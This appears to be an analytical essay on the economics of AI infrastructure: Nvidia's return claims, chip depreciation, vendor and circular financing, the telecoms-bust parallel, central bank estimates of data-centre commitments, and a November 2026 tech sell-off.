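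Shares can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rush. According to Wheatley, Nvidia's shares slid for a week in November 2026 around Huang's resignation, even though the company was about to report that sales had doubled. They rose more than 4% in late trading after the results. Someone who bought before the slide and sold during it would have lost money even though Nvidia's customers were still buying everything it could make.

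## How sellers calculate the returns on buying AI infrastructure

Suppliers of AI infrastructure can keep growing only while customers expect the equipment to pay for itself, so they publish calculations in which it does. Most of these include what a machine could earn but leave out much of what it costs to own.

### What a data centre has to earn

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build, of which 60 is chips that last five years and 40 is buildings that last twenty. It costs 6 a year to run. The owner needs yearly revenue of twice the yearly cost, including depreciation, to keep half of that revenue as operating profit.

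| | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, cost per year | 12 | 20 |
| Buildings, cost per year | 2 | 2 |
| Running costs | 6 | 6 |
| Total yearly cost | 20 | 28 |
| Revenue needed for a 50% margin | 40 | 56 |

If the chips wear out or become obsolete two years early, the owner needs 40% more revenue. The operating profit still has to cover interest and tax. The calculation also assumes that customers use all the capacity. If they use only 80%, the owner has to charge 25% more for each hour it sells.

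These proportions are realistic. In August 2025, Huang told analysts that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $35 billion. Under the example's assumptions, a $55 billion data centre needs $22 billion of revenue a year if its chips last five years, and about $31 billion if they last three.

### "The more you buy, the more you save"

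Huang has used this line on stage for years. At the Computex trade show in June 2024, he explained that adding GPUs to a computer system can speed up suitable work a hundredfold while raising the system's cost by about 50%. Each task then costs about 98.5% less, even though the buyer pays more for the system. A company with enormous amounts of such work does save money, but one with a fixed amount saves only if it buys a much smaller system. Huang called this "CEO math" and said it was "not accurate, but it is correct".

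Nvidia's finance team claimed more specifically in May 2024 that cloud providers could earn $5 over four years for every $1 they spent on its equipment. Tunguz (2024) quotes the claim and adds that the figure would soon reach $7. The $5 is the rent that clouds charge for the chips, or $1.25 a year. With buildings and running costs included in the example's proportions, the yearly cost is about 38 cents, which gives an operating margin of 69%. Tunguz put AWS's actual margin at 38%. AWS sells many other things, and its costs include staff and research, but the difference is large enough to suggest that $5 was the best case, and Nvidia said only that clouds had "an opportunity" to earn it.

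In October 2025, NVIDIA announced that a $5 million rack of its Blackwell chips could generate $75 million by selling tokens from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download for free. It called this a 15-fold return on investment, but the $75 million is revenue, and a return normally means profit. The announcement did not include a token price, a time period or running costs. Another NVIDIA page gives the same $5 million and $75 million for a different model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so NVIDIA probably did not calculate the figures separately for each model.

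This revenue comes from the people who use the model. A company that rents the rack to sell tokens pays the rent out of that revenue, so adding it to the $5 of rent would count the rent twice. The calculation also depends on token prices staying up while rivals install the same machines. Nvidia said in its announcement that Blackwell had cut the cost of producing a token 15-fold. If competition cut token prices by as much, the $75 million in revenue would fall to $5 million, which is what the rack cost.

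Nvidia has also argued that its systems are a better deal than free alternatives. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Showcases Why Buying Its AI Servers Delivers a Higher ROI* reported this claim in September 2025, and Huang repeated it in his March 2026 keynote. He said that a one-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years even when empty, so a customer should fill it with the most productive chips available.

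The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how many tokens rival chips produce. If the site costs 40 and Nvidia's chips cost 60, free rival chips are better value whenever they produce more than 40% as many tokens as Nvidia's from the same power. Nvidia is therefore claiming that rival chips don't reach 40%. That may be true of a start-up's first product, but Google and Amazon would be unlikely to run so much of their business on chips that bad.

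Huang also gave the latest version of the revenue calculation in the March keynote. According to NVIDIA's transcript, he described services priced from free to $150 per million tokens. He then divided a data centre's power equally between four of these tiers and concluded that Vera Rubin, the newest system, would earn five times as much as Blackwell. He thought the top price would hardly trouble a research team using 50 million tokens a day. That team would pay $7,500 a day, or nearly $2 million over 250 working days. Some teams would gladly pay that, but the calculation works only if there are enough of them to use a quarter of the power in every data centre that buys Rubin.

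Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, a conference report by an engineer who follows large computer systems, takes Huang's chart to mean that a gigawatt of Blackwell would earn $30 billion a year and a gigawatt of Rubin $150 billion, more than OpenAI and Anthropic now earn combined. Lockwood objects that Huang leaves out construction and electricity and assumes that customers use every chip all year. He adds that a new system can take a year to start earning. His estimate of $10 billion to build a gigawatt is almost certainly too low, since Huang's figure for an empty site is four times that, but a higher cost strengthens his objection. He accepts that Rubin is better value than Blackwell. He thinks these charts are really for investors and that Huang talked about tokens mostly when discussing money.

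### Surveys that sellers pay for

Microsoft has commissioned the research firm IDC to ask businesses what they gain from AI. In the 2023 survey, companies reported an average return of $3.50 for every dollar they invested. In 2024, the average for generative AI was $3.70, and the leading companies reported about $10. In the 2025 edition, the most advanced users reported returns roughly three times as high as those of slow adopters.

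These figures count customers' benefits, so they are more relevant to a buyer than token revenue is. But they are managers' own estimates, and a manager who approved a purchase has reason to think well of it. Companies that tried AI and gave up are unlikely to appear among the satisfied users. The gap between leaders and slow adopters may also reflect good management, since well-run companies probably do better with most software.

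The definition of "invested" matters as much. If a company spends $1 on software and another $2 on retraining staff and reorganising work, a benefit of $3.70 comes to $1.23 for each dollar spent, which is still a gain but a much smaller one.

Sellers also pick individual customers as examples. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that the bank RBC had cut the time to write reports from hours to minutes, that Unilever had halved the cost of some of its content, and that Salesforce's engineers were at least 30% more productive at writing new code. These claims may all be accurate, but they are weak evidence about the typical customer, because Kress could leave out customers with disappointing results.

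### Order books and the risk of building too little

Sellers point to orders to show that demand is real. Kress told analysts on the same November 2025 call that Nvidia had "visibility" of $500 billion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin systems from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, and that the clouds were sold out. By March 2026, Huang expected at least $1 trillion through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

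Nvidia's $500 billion forecast was right, and it was a mistake to dismiss it as salesmanship. The company is on course for about $424 billion of revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2027, up from more than $200 billion the year before, with most of it from data centres in both years. If its forecast of 75% growth holds, revenue will reach about $740 billion the following year, so its $1 trillion forecast now looks cautious.

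An order book records what customers have agreed to pay, and they agree before they know what they will earn. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), citing a company filing, puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. Its suppliers count such commitments as future sales, but Anthropic's revenue is running at $81 billion a year, so it needs to keep growing to pay them.

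Pichai argued differently on Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, saying that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said surplus infrastructure would have a long useful life and Google could use it elsewhere in its business. This was reasonable for Google, because a company can buy fewer servers next year if it has too many, but it may permanently lose customers it can't serve. Google Cloud's sales have since doubled in a year.

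The argument works much less well for the industry as a whole. If three cloud providers each build enough capacity to serve half the market they expect, together they will build 150% of what it needs, even though each acted sensibly. Pichai also assumed that the infrastructure would have a long useful life, which critics dispute.

### Cheaper tokens and the Jevons paradox

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made it worth using engines for more things. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could run a strong model cheaply, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. Nadella replied online that this was the Jevons paradox again and that cheaper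 AI would make its use "skyrocket".

Whether he was right depends on how much token use grows. If a chip produces ten times as many tokens, the world needs more chips only if people use more than ten times as many tokens. If the price of a token falls to a tenth, total spending also rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Jevons thought that using coal more efficiently increased total coal consumption, but efficiency doesn't always have this effect. For example, people with efficient refrigerators don't usually buy more of them.

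So far AI seems to meet the condition, since Nvidia's sales have doubled over the past year while its chips became far more productive. Google reported a 40% rise in tokens over three months for its developer interface, which would be about a 3.8-fold rise over a year. At that pace, revenue from the interface would fall only if the average price per token dropped by more than 74%.

Nadella's argument leaves out who benefits from more use of AI. Companies selling new chips do, but owners of old chips have to match the lower token price with less efficient machines, so a data centre built last year can lose money even as total spending rises.

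### How long a chip lasts

Companies spread a chip's cost over several years as a yearly expense called depreciation. They choose the number of years, within accounting rules and subject to audit. According to theCUBE Research, Amazon depreciated its servers over three years in 2019 and six by 2024, while Alphabet and Microsoft went from four years to six in 2023. Each extension raised reported profits without changing how much cash the company had spent.

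Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the chips have an economic life of only two to three years. In November 2025 he estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. That is about $59 billion a year across several companies. It would seriously reduce their profits but not wipe them out, since Alphabet alone made an operating profit of $40.6 billion last quarter. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have observed them lasting that long.

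Burry is probably wrong if he means that the chips break. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google and Microsoft kept several older models in service for seven to nine years. At one American supercomputing centre, operators replaced 0.36% of Nvidia's A100 chips a year and 0.82% of the newer H100s. Kress said in November 2025 that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Sees Compute Revenue Exploding to $1 Trillion in Just Two Years* reports that Huang observed rental prices rising for older chips.

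A working chip may still be a bad investment. The investment manager Chris Brightman argues in Fortune (2026) that an asset's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers its purchase, running and financing costs. By that definition, he estimates that the chips last well short of the five or six years assumed in the accounts. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) reconstructs Meta's stock of chips from public data and argues that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough.

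Companies disagree about how long servers last. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, compiled from company filings, shows that Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025, which added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. Behind the Balance Sheet adds that Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for retiring other equipment early, and quotes Amazon's explanation that AI and machine learning were developing faster. That same month, Meta lengthened its estimate for servers to five and a half years. Meta uses its servers for its own advertising and apps, so it may be able to reuse old ones more easily, but the change also raised its profits.

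The accounting analyst Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is more concerned about how the rules treat a change of estimate than about the companies' estimates, which he does not find unreasonable. Suppose a chip costs 60 and its owner expects it to last five years, so the owner records a cost of 12 a year. After two years, with 36 left to record, the owner raises the expected life to six years in total. The 36 is spread over the remaining four years, so the yearly cost drops to 9. It would have been 10 if the owner had expected six years from the start, so the later years look cheaper than they should.

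Zeoli points out that even if six years is the right period over which to spread a chip's cost, a company that keeps doubling its purchases will report better profits than it will when growth slows. This is because a chip earns most when it is new, and such a company always has mostly young chips. In an invented example, a chip costs 60 and brings in 30, 20, 12, 8, 5 and 3 over six years. If the owner records a cost of 10 each year, the chip shows profits of 20, 10 and 2, then losses of 2, 5 and 7.

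Nvidia has made conflicting claims about how long its chips stay useful. In March 2025, Huang joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, nobody would be able to give away the previous generation, and called himself the "chief revenue destroyer". A year later he promised that Nvidia's systems would have long useful lives. He also said that power limits every data centre and that Rubin earns five times as much as Blackwell from the same power. If that were true, an owner with no spare power would have good reason to replace Blackwell with Rubin as soon as it could. So either the fivefold gain is exaggerated or Blackwell's useful life could be short. For now, the fivefold gain and a long life for Blackwell can both look true because Nvidia can't make enough chips to replace the old ones. The six-year estimate won't be properly tested until the shortage ends.

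### What the build-out needs and what AI earns

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published *AI's $600B Question*. He started with the annual rate that Nvidia's data-centre sales were expected to reach by the end of that year, about $150 billion, and doubled it because chips are roughly half the cost of owning a data centre. He then doubled it again so that the companies using the data centres could earn a 50% margin. He found that actual AI revenue was only a small part of the resulting $600 billion.

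Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion last quarter, or about $430 billion a year, so the same method now gives $1.72 trillion. But Cahn's calculation compares a year's purchases with a year's revenue, although the chips will earn money for several years. It therefore overstates what customers have to pay now. It is a fair estimate of what they would have to pay each year if construction continued at the same pace until every old chip had needed replacing.

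The earlier example gives the shorter-term figure. If chips are 60% of the cost, $430 billion of Nvidia equipment implies $717 billion of data centres. Each year's worth of data centres would need $287 billion of annual revenue if the chips last five years, or $402 billion if they last three.

AI developers are growing very fast but remain well short of this. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the quarter to September and was profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The $81 billion in its filing is a run rate, meaning a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. On Nvidia's November 2025 call, Kress put Anthropic's run rate for the previous month at $7 billion. Anthropic also warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped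 to an $81 Billion*).

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports about $50 billion. The lower figure fits the quarter better, since $70 billion would mean that OpenAI earned nearly $6 billion of the $10 billion in September alone.

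| Revenue per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cahn's method with Nvidia's latest sales | $1,720 billion |
| Needed for one year of building, chips lasting three years | $402 billion |
| Needed for one year of building, chips lasting five years | $287 billion |
| Growth in cloud sales at Amazon, Microsoft and Google over the past year | $157 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $131 billion |

The last two rows overlap, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay cloud providers much of what they earn. The table also leaves out AI that pays for itself indirectly. Huang said in November 2025 that a new AI model had increased ad conversions on Instagram by more than 5%. Meta would record the resulting income as advertising revenue.

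It is also unfair to expect this year's revenue to pay for data centres that are still under construction. A year ago, the four biggest spenders were building at a rate of about $457 billion a year. Under the example's assumptions, that spending required $183 billion of new annual revenue, and the three clouds have since added $157 billion. At Google Cloud's actual margin of 36% instead of the assumed 50%, they would have needed only about $143 billion. The comparison is rough, because Meta has no cloud business and some of the new revenue is for ordinary computing, but it suggests that the clouds' past spending is paying off about as well as it needed to.

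The returns will be harder to achieve in 2026, when the four companies expect to spend about $730 billion. That would require roughly $290 billion of new revenue at a 50% margin, or $230 billion at Google's margin. If AWS grows by 40%, as Jassy predicts, and Azure and Google Cloud repeat this year's growth rates, they will add about $264 billion, which leaves little room for a slowdown. Much of the money would have to come from AI developers, some of which also rely on investment from their suppliers. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

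## Sellers that finance their own customers

OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, and many neoclouds buy their chips with borrowed money. Often one of their suppliers covers the difference. In vendor financing, a seller lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts, and they then buy its products. Investors call it circular financing when the money a supplier puts into a customer comes back as sales.

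Neither practice is new, and both are generally legal. They matter here because AI infrastructure sellers cite their sales as evidence of real demand for AI, and a sale the seller financed is weaker evidence than one an unrelated buyer paid for.

### How a financed sale works

Suppose a chip maker spends $25 million a year making chips and sells them for $100 million to companies that pay with revenue from their own customers. It then meets a start-up that wants to rent out chips but has no money.

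1. The chip maker buys $60 million of the start-up's shares.
2. The start-up spends the $60 million on chips, which cost $15 million to make.
3. The chip maker reports sales of $160 million, up 60%.

| | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Money from end users | $100m | $100m |
| Reported sales | $100m | $160m |
| Reported gross profit | $75m | $120m |
| Cash left after making chips and buying shares | $75m | $60m |

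The chip maker's gross profit has risen 60% and its leftover cash has fallen 20%, though end users haven't spent any more. In return, the chip maker owns part of the start-up, which may turn out to be a good investment if the start-up finds customers. If the start-up fails, the chip maker has to write off $60 million, but it is only $15 million poorer than if it had not done the deal, because the other $45 million was its own money coming back. Financing customers is therefore much cheaper for a company with Nvidia's margins than for one with thin margins.

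How easily an outsider can spot a financed sale depends on how the seller finances it. When a seller buys shares in a customer, the cash-flow statement lists the purchase separately from operations and capital expenditure, so free cash flow looks the same as if the customer had paid with money from elsewhere. When a seller gives customers longer to pay, it records the sale at once but receives the cash later, so customers' unpaid bills accumulate. A guarantee moves no cash unless the customer defaults, so readers have to look for it in the notes to the accounts. Under American accounting rules, a seller that overpays for a customer's shares has to subtract the excess from its revenue, but shares in a private start-up are hard to value.

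The loop can also include more companies. A cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer rents computing power from it, and the cloud company buys chips to serve the developer. If new investors later pay a higher price for the developer's shares, the cloud company also records a gain on its stake.

### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, promoted the figure, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in a 1998 report.

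Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim using public statistics on network traffic and capacity. They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, then roughly doubled each year. Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) estimates the traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance links. The right-hand column below shows what the hundred-day claim would have implied.

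| End of year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Doubling every year is still very fast growth, but a company deciding how much cable to lay needed to know how fast traffic was growing, and the number it heard most often came from people selling network capacity.

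Telephone equipment makers lent money to the companies laying the cable. By 2000, Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion to customer financing, about a quarter of its yearly sales, and its Canadian rival Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sent phone calls and data by radio between rooftop antennas. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report higher revenue. In 2009 an appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it went bankrupt.

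Lucent's sales fell by more than half in two years, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009. Cisco had lent less and survived comfortably, but it wrote off more than $2 billion of surplus inventory in 2001. Its shares fell from about $80 in March 2000 to under $9 in October 2002 and, excluding dividends, did not close above their 2000 peak until December 2025.

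In a 2003 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Elise Couper, John Hejkal and Alexander Wolman traced how telecom capital spending rose sharply and was followed by many bankruptcies. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites their study and adds that demand eventually caught up with the networks, though many of the companies that built them failed.

Those companies failed because their debts came due before they had enough customers. If a company lays sixteen times as much cable as people need and demand doubles every year, the cable is full after four years. But if the company borrowed $10 billion at 10%, it owes $4 billion in interest over those years, while much of its network is idle. Global Crossing, an undersea cable company, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.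 The new owner could make money at prices that had bankrupted the old one. The owner of an AI data centre has less time to wait for customers, because cloud companies expect their servers to last about six years, while fibre from 1999 still worked ten years later.

### What Nvidia has put into its customers

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced Nvidia's most ambitious plan, a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion for each gigawatt of data centres that OpenAI built with Nvidia's systems. Huang estimated that Nvidia receives about $35 billion of the cost of a gigawatt, so it would have returned about 29 cents of every dollar OpenAI paid it, in exchange for shares. For each gigawatt, OpenAI would still have needed to raise the remaining $25 billion and the cost of the buildings elsewhere. The plan never became a contract in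 that form, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

Announced figures are often ceilings like this one, and the amounts that Nvidia has actually paid are smaller:

| Recipient or type of support | Amount announced | What Nvidia has paid or must pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | up to $100 billion (September 2025) | replaced by an agreement to buy $30 billion of shares (February 2026) |
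| Anthropic | up to $10 billion (November 2025) | part of it in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion (January 2026) | $2 billion, on top of earlier investments |
| Commitments involving neoclouds | $32 billion (October 2026) | due only if the neoclouds raise money and open their sites |
| Guarantees of customers' obligations | up to $118 billion (October 2026) | nothing unless customers fail to pay |

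The last two totals come from inews24's *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (2026), a Korean report on Nvidia's November results. Over three months, the commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion and the guarantees rose from $108.5 billion. Nvidia told investors it could reduce or cancel some of the commitments.

Other chip makers do this too. In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. In effect AMD is offering a discount at the expense of its shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

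Even if Nvidia had bought all of its $101 billion of shareholdings in customers this fiscal year, and those customers had spent all the money on its chips, that would account for 24% of the $424 billion of sales it expects for the year. The remaining sales would still be about 50% more than its total sales the year before. The share of sales funded by Nvidia's own money is probably much lower than 24%, because it bought some of the stakes earlier and their recorded value may include price gains.

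If the guarantees had supported another $118 billion of chip sales this year, the remaining unsupported sales would be about the same as last year's total. This is again an extreme case, because a guarantee on a data-centre lease covers years of payments, and much of that money goes on things other than chips. Hyperscalers also bought more than half of Nvidia's data-centre chips last quarter without needing its help. But Tunguz calculates that in the quarter to July, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose by 13%, while sales to its other customers, the ones that need financing, rose by 25%. He adds up $581 billion of commitments of all kinds at Nvidia. Nearly half of that is promises to buy parts from suppliers, which reflect the demand Nvidia expects but don't finance its customers' purchases.

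Nvidia has started to attach conditions to its support. On the November results call, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was reviewing future investments and guarantees strictly. According to 钛媒体's *英伟达临时CEO：未来投资AI供应链将更“审慎”和“严谨”*, she said that buyers without an investment-grade credit rating, including the listed neoclouds and all private companies, must first find customers of their own who will use the chips. The rule is sensible and would have excluded a buyer like Winstar if Lucent had applied it honestly. It works less well when the end customer is OpenAI or Anthropic, because Nvidia has invested in both, and a neocloud could satisfy the rule by signing a lease with either one.

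### What central banks count

The chip makers' support is a small part of a larger set of promises. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) each published estimates of what the technology companies have agreed to pay for AI without recording it as debt. Central banks don't sell chips or own data centres, so they have less reason to exaggerate than Nvidia or its critics in the markets.

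*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga and colleagues, 2026), an ECB analysis published on 18 November, cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital equipment by 2030, as Croucher reports. If the count starts in 2026, that averages $1.1 trillion a year, about one and a half times what the four largest spenders forecast for this year. The ECB also found that free cash flow had turned negative this year at most American hyperscalers, which used to pay for data centres out of profits and now have to borrow for some of them.

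Other companies do much of the borrowing. In the arrangement that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, a hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre or chips that another company will own. The owner uses the promised payments as security to borrow from banks, bond investors or private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies). Under American accounting rules a company records a lease only when it starts using the asset, so the hyperscaler shows no liability during construction. The ECB called these commitments "debt-like in economic terms".

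For example, Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80% of a $27 billion joint venture for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which kept all of the debt off Meta's balance sheet. A rating agency gave the bonds a strong grade, A+, but they paid investors 6.58% a year. That rate is high for an A+ bond and suggests that buyers thought the bonds riskier than the agency did.

The ECB estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic together had more than $4 trillion of such commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt behind the build-out to move gradually onto the companies' books, making them look more indebted and lowering their credit ratings.

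Chip makers often finance the cloud providers and AI developers that buy or lease their chips, a practice called circular financing. According to an ECB analysis, such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". The analysis also covers the income that Alphabet and Amazon report from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, which is their customer. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in his foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". By intrinsic demand he presumably meant what customers would buy without their suppliers' financial help, and no outsider knows which purchases would have gone ahead anyway.

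The Fed's figures are slightly lower. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started at seven companies. It also counted at least another $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. The Fed left out Anthropic, which the ECB included. Anthropic's later share filing put its commitments at $900.9 billion, so its omission may explain much of the difference, although the two banks also used different methods.

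Both totals sound more alarming than they are. They add up payments over many years without discounting the later ones to today's value, and the Fed says they are not directly comparable with debt. A family that signs a ten-year lease at $20,000 a year has promised to pay $200,000, but it is not $200,000 in debt, because it gets housing in return for each payment. Adding companies' commitments together can also count the same building more than once. If Anthropic promises to pay a cloud company for space in a data centre, and the cloud company promises to pay the building's owner, the ECB's total includes both promises.

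Some of the guarantees are riskier than leases because the chip makers influence whether they will have to pay. 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that the Fed found GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. Suppose a lender accepts $60 million of chips as security and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth at least $20 million in three years. If they then sell for only $5 million, the chip maker owes $15 million. A much better new chip would lower the price of old ones, so a company that improves its products as fast as Nvidia does makes it more likely that it will have to pay on its own guarantees. A slump in demand would also lower the price of old chips, just as the chip maker's sales were falling.

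The Fed also examined who would bear the losses. Life insurers, private lenders and funds that buy riskier bonds hold the riskier parts of the debt raised by data-centre developers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and others connected with the build-out. Borrowing linked to advanced computing passed $680 billion in the year to October, about five times the total for all of 2023. It made up about 31% of the bonds issued by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6%.

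The ECB compared the shift to debt with both the dotcom and the subprime mortgage bubbles. The dotcom comparison is closer. Many of the final borrowers in the subprime crisis were households that could not repay, whereas Alphabet and Microsoft make large operating profits. Vujčić also wrote that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets. But OpenAI and some of the neoclouds resemble the weaker telecoms companies of the dotcom era, because they can pay what they have promised only if their sales keep growing quickly. The ECB also warned that creditors could lose money through overbuilding even if AI transforms the economy, as Global Crossing's bondholders did while the internet spread.

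### The defence of supplier finance

Suppliers have long financed the early stages of new markets, including electricity, which executives now compare with AI. In the 1880s and 1890s, Edison's company and its rival Thomson-Houston, which merged in 1892 to form General Electric, sold generators to local electric companies that could not afford them and took shares and bonds as part of the payment. In the financial panic of 1893, General Electric ran short of cash and nearly failed, and it had to sell many of these securities for a fraction of their face value. In 1905 it set up a subsidiary, Electric Bond and Share, to finance utilities. The utilities had real customers, and many towns would probably have got electricity later without the equipment makers' money.

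Nvidia argues that its investments serve a similar purpose. In November 2025, Huang defended them as a way to ensure that all the leading models run on Nvidia's chips. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he told analysts, quoted in Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). This makes commercial sense because many of Nvidia's customers are designing their own chips. It also means Nvidia might invest in a developer for reasons unrelated to whether that developer will ever make a profit.

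Nvidia can afford these risks far better than Lucent could. Its guarantees are about 28% of its expected sales for the year, a share similar to that of Lucent's commitments in 2000, but less than six months of its current profits would cover them. Lucent's commitments were several times its profit for that year.

The strongest difference from the telecoms boom is the customers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $7 billion in October 2025 to $81 billion a year later. It doubled about every hundred days, which is coincidentally the rate that network companies wrongly claimed for internet traffic. Anthropic's figure comes from a filing to sell shares, where false statements can lead to lawsuits and prosecution. Some of its customers are presumably start-ups spending investors' money, and one company's sales are not the whole industry's. But much of the fibre in 2001 was unused,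 whereas cloud providers now can't install chips fast enough.

Croucher notes that even the ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in November that hyperscalers' heavy borrowing in bond markets had raised their own costs but had only small, temporary effects on similar companies (Lagarde, 2026). She added that AI borrowing was still at an early stage and that its later effects were uncertain. According to Fan's summary of its report, the Fed thinks investment may soon grow faster than in the 1990s telecoms cycle, but hyperscalers' strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, judged the risks to financial stability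 "moderate" if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

The type of lender may also help. Slok (2026), a paper for the ECB's annual forum, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are providing much more of the money than in earlier booms. They can wait because they don't have depositors who can withdraw their money overnight. Torsten Slok is the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm that lends to AI projects, so he would be expected to like this structure, but his point about sudden withdrawals is sound. His example is a data centre with a useful life of 20 years, which a pension fund can finance with money it won't need for 20 years. That works for the building, but most of the money goes on equipment with a much shorter life, and being able to wait doesn't help a lender whose security is six-year-old chips.

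### The sell-off of November 2026

The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 10% in the week to Friday 20 November 2026, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. The companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Nvidia's shares fell 23%, even though it had just reported record sales. Several events that could have caused the selling happened within a few days.

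| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| 13 November | The Fed publishes its report on financial stability |
| 17 November | Nvidia reports its results, and the Wall Street Journal reports a civil inquiry into the company |
| 18 November | The ECB publishes its review, and the Fed releases the minutes of its October meeting |
| 19 November | Anthropic's share listing, the largest ever |
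| 20 November | Reuters reports that the inquiry covers accounting, and Nvidia's shares fall 14% in a day |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang |

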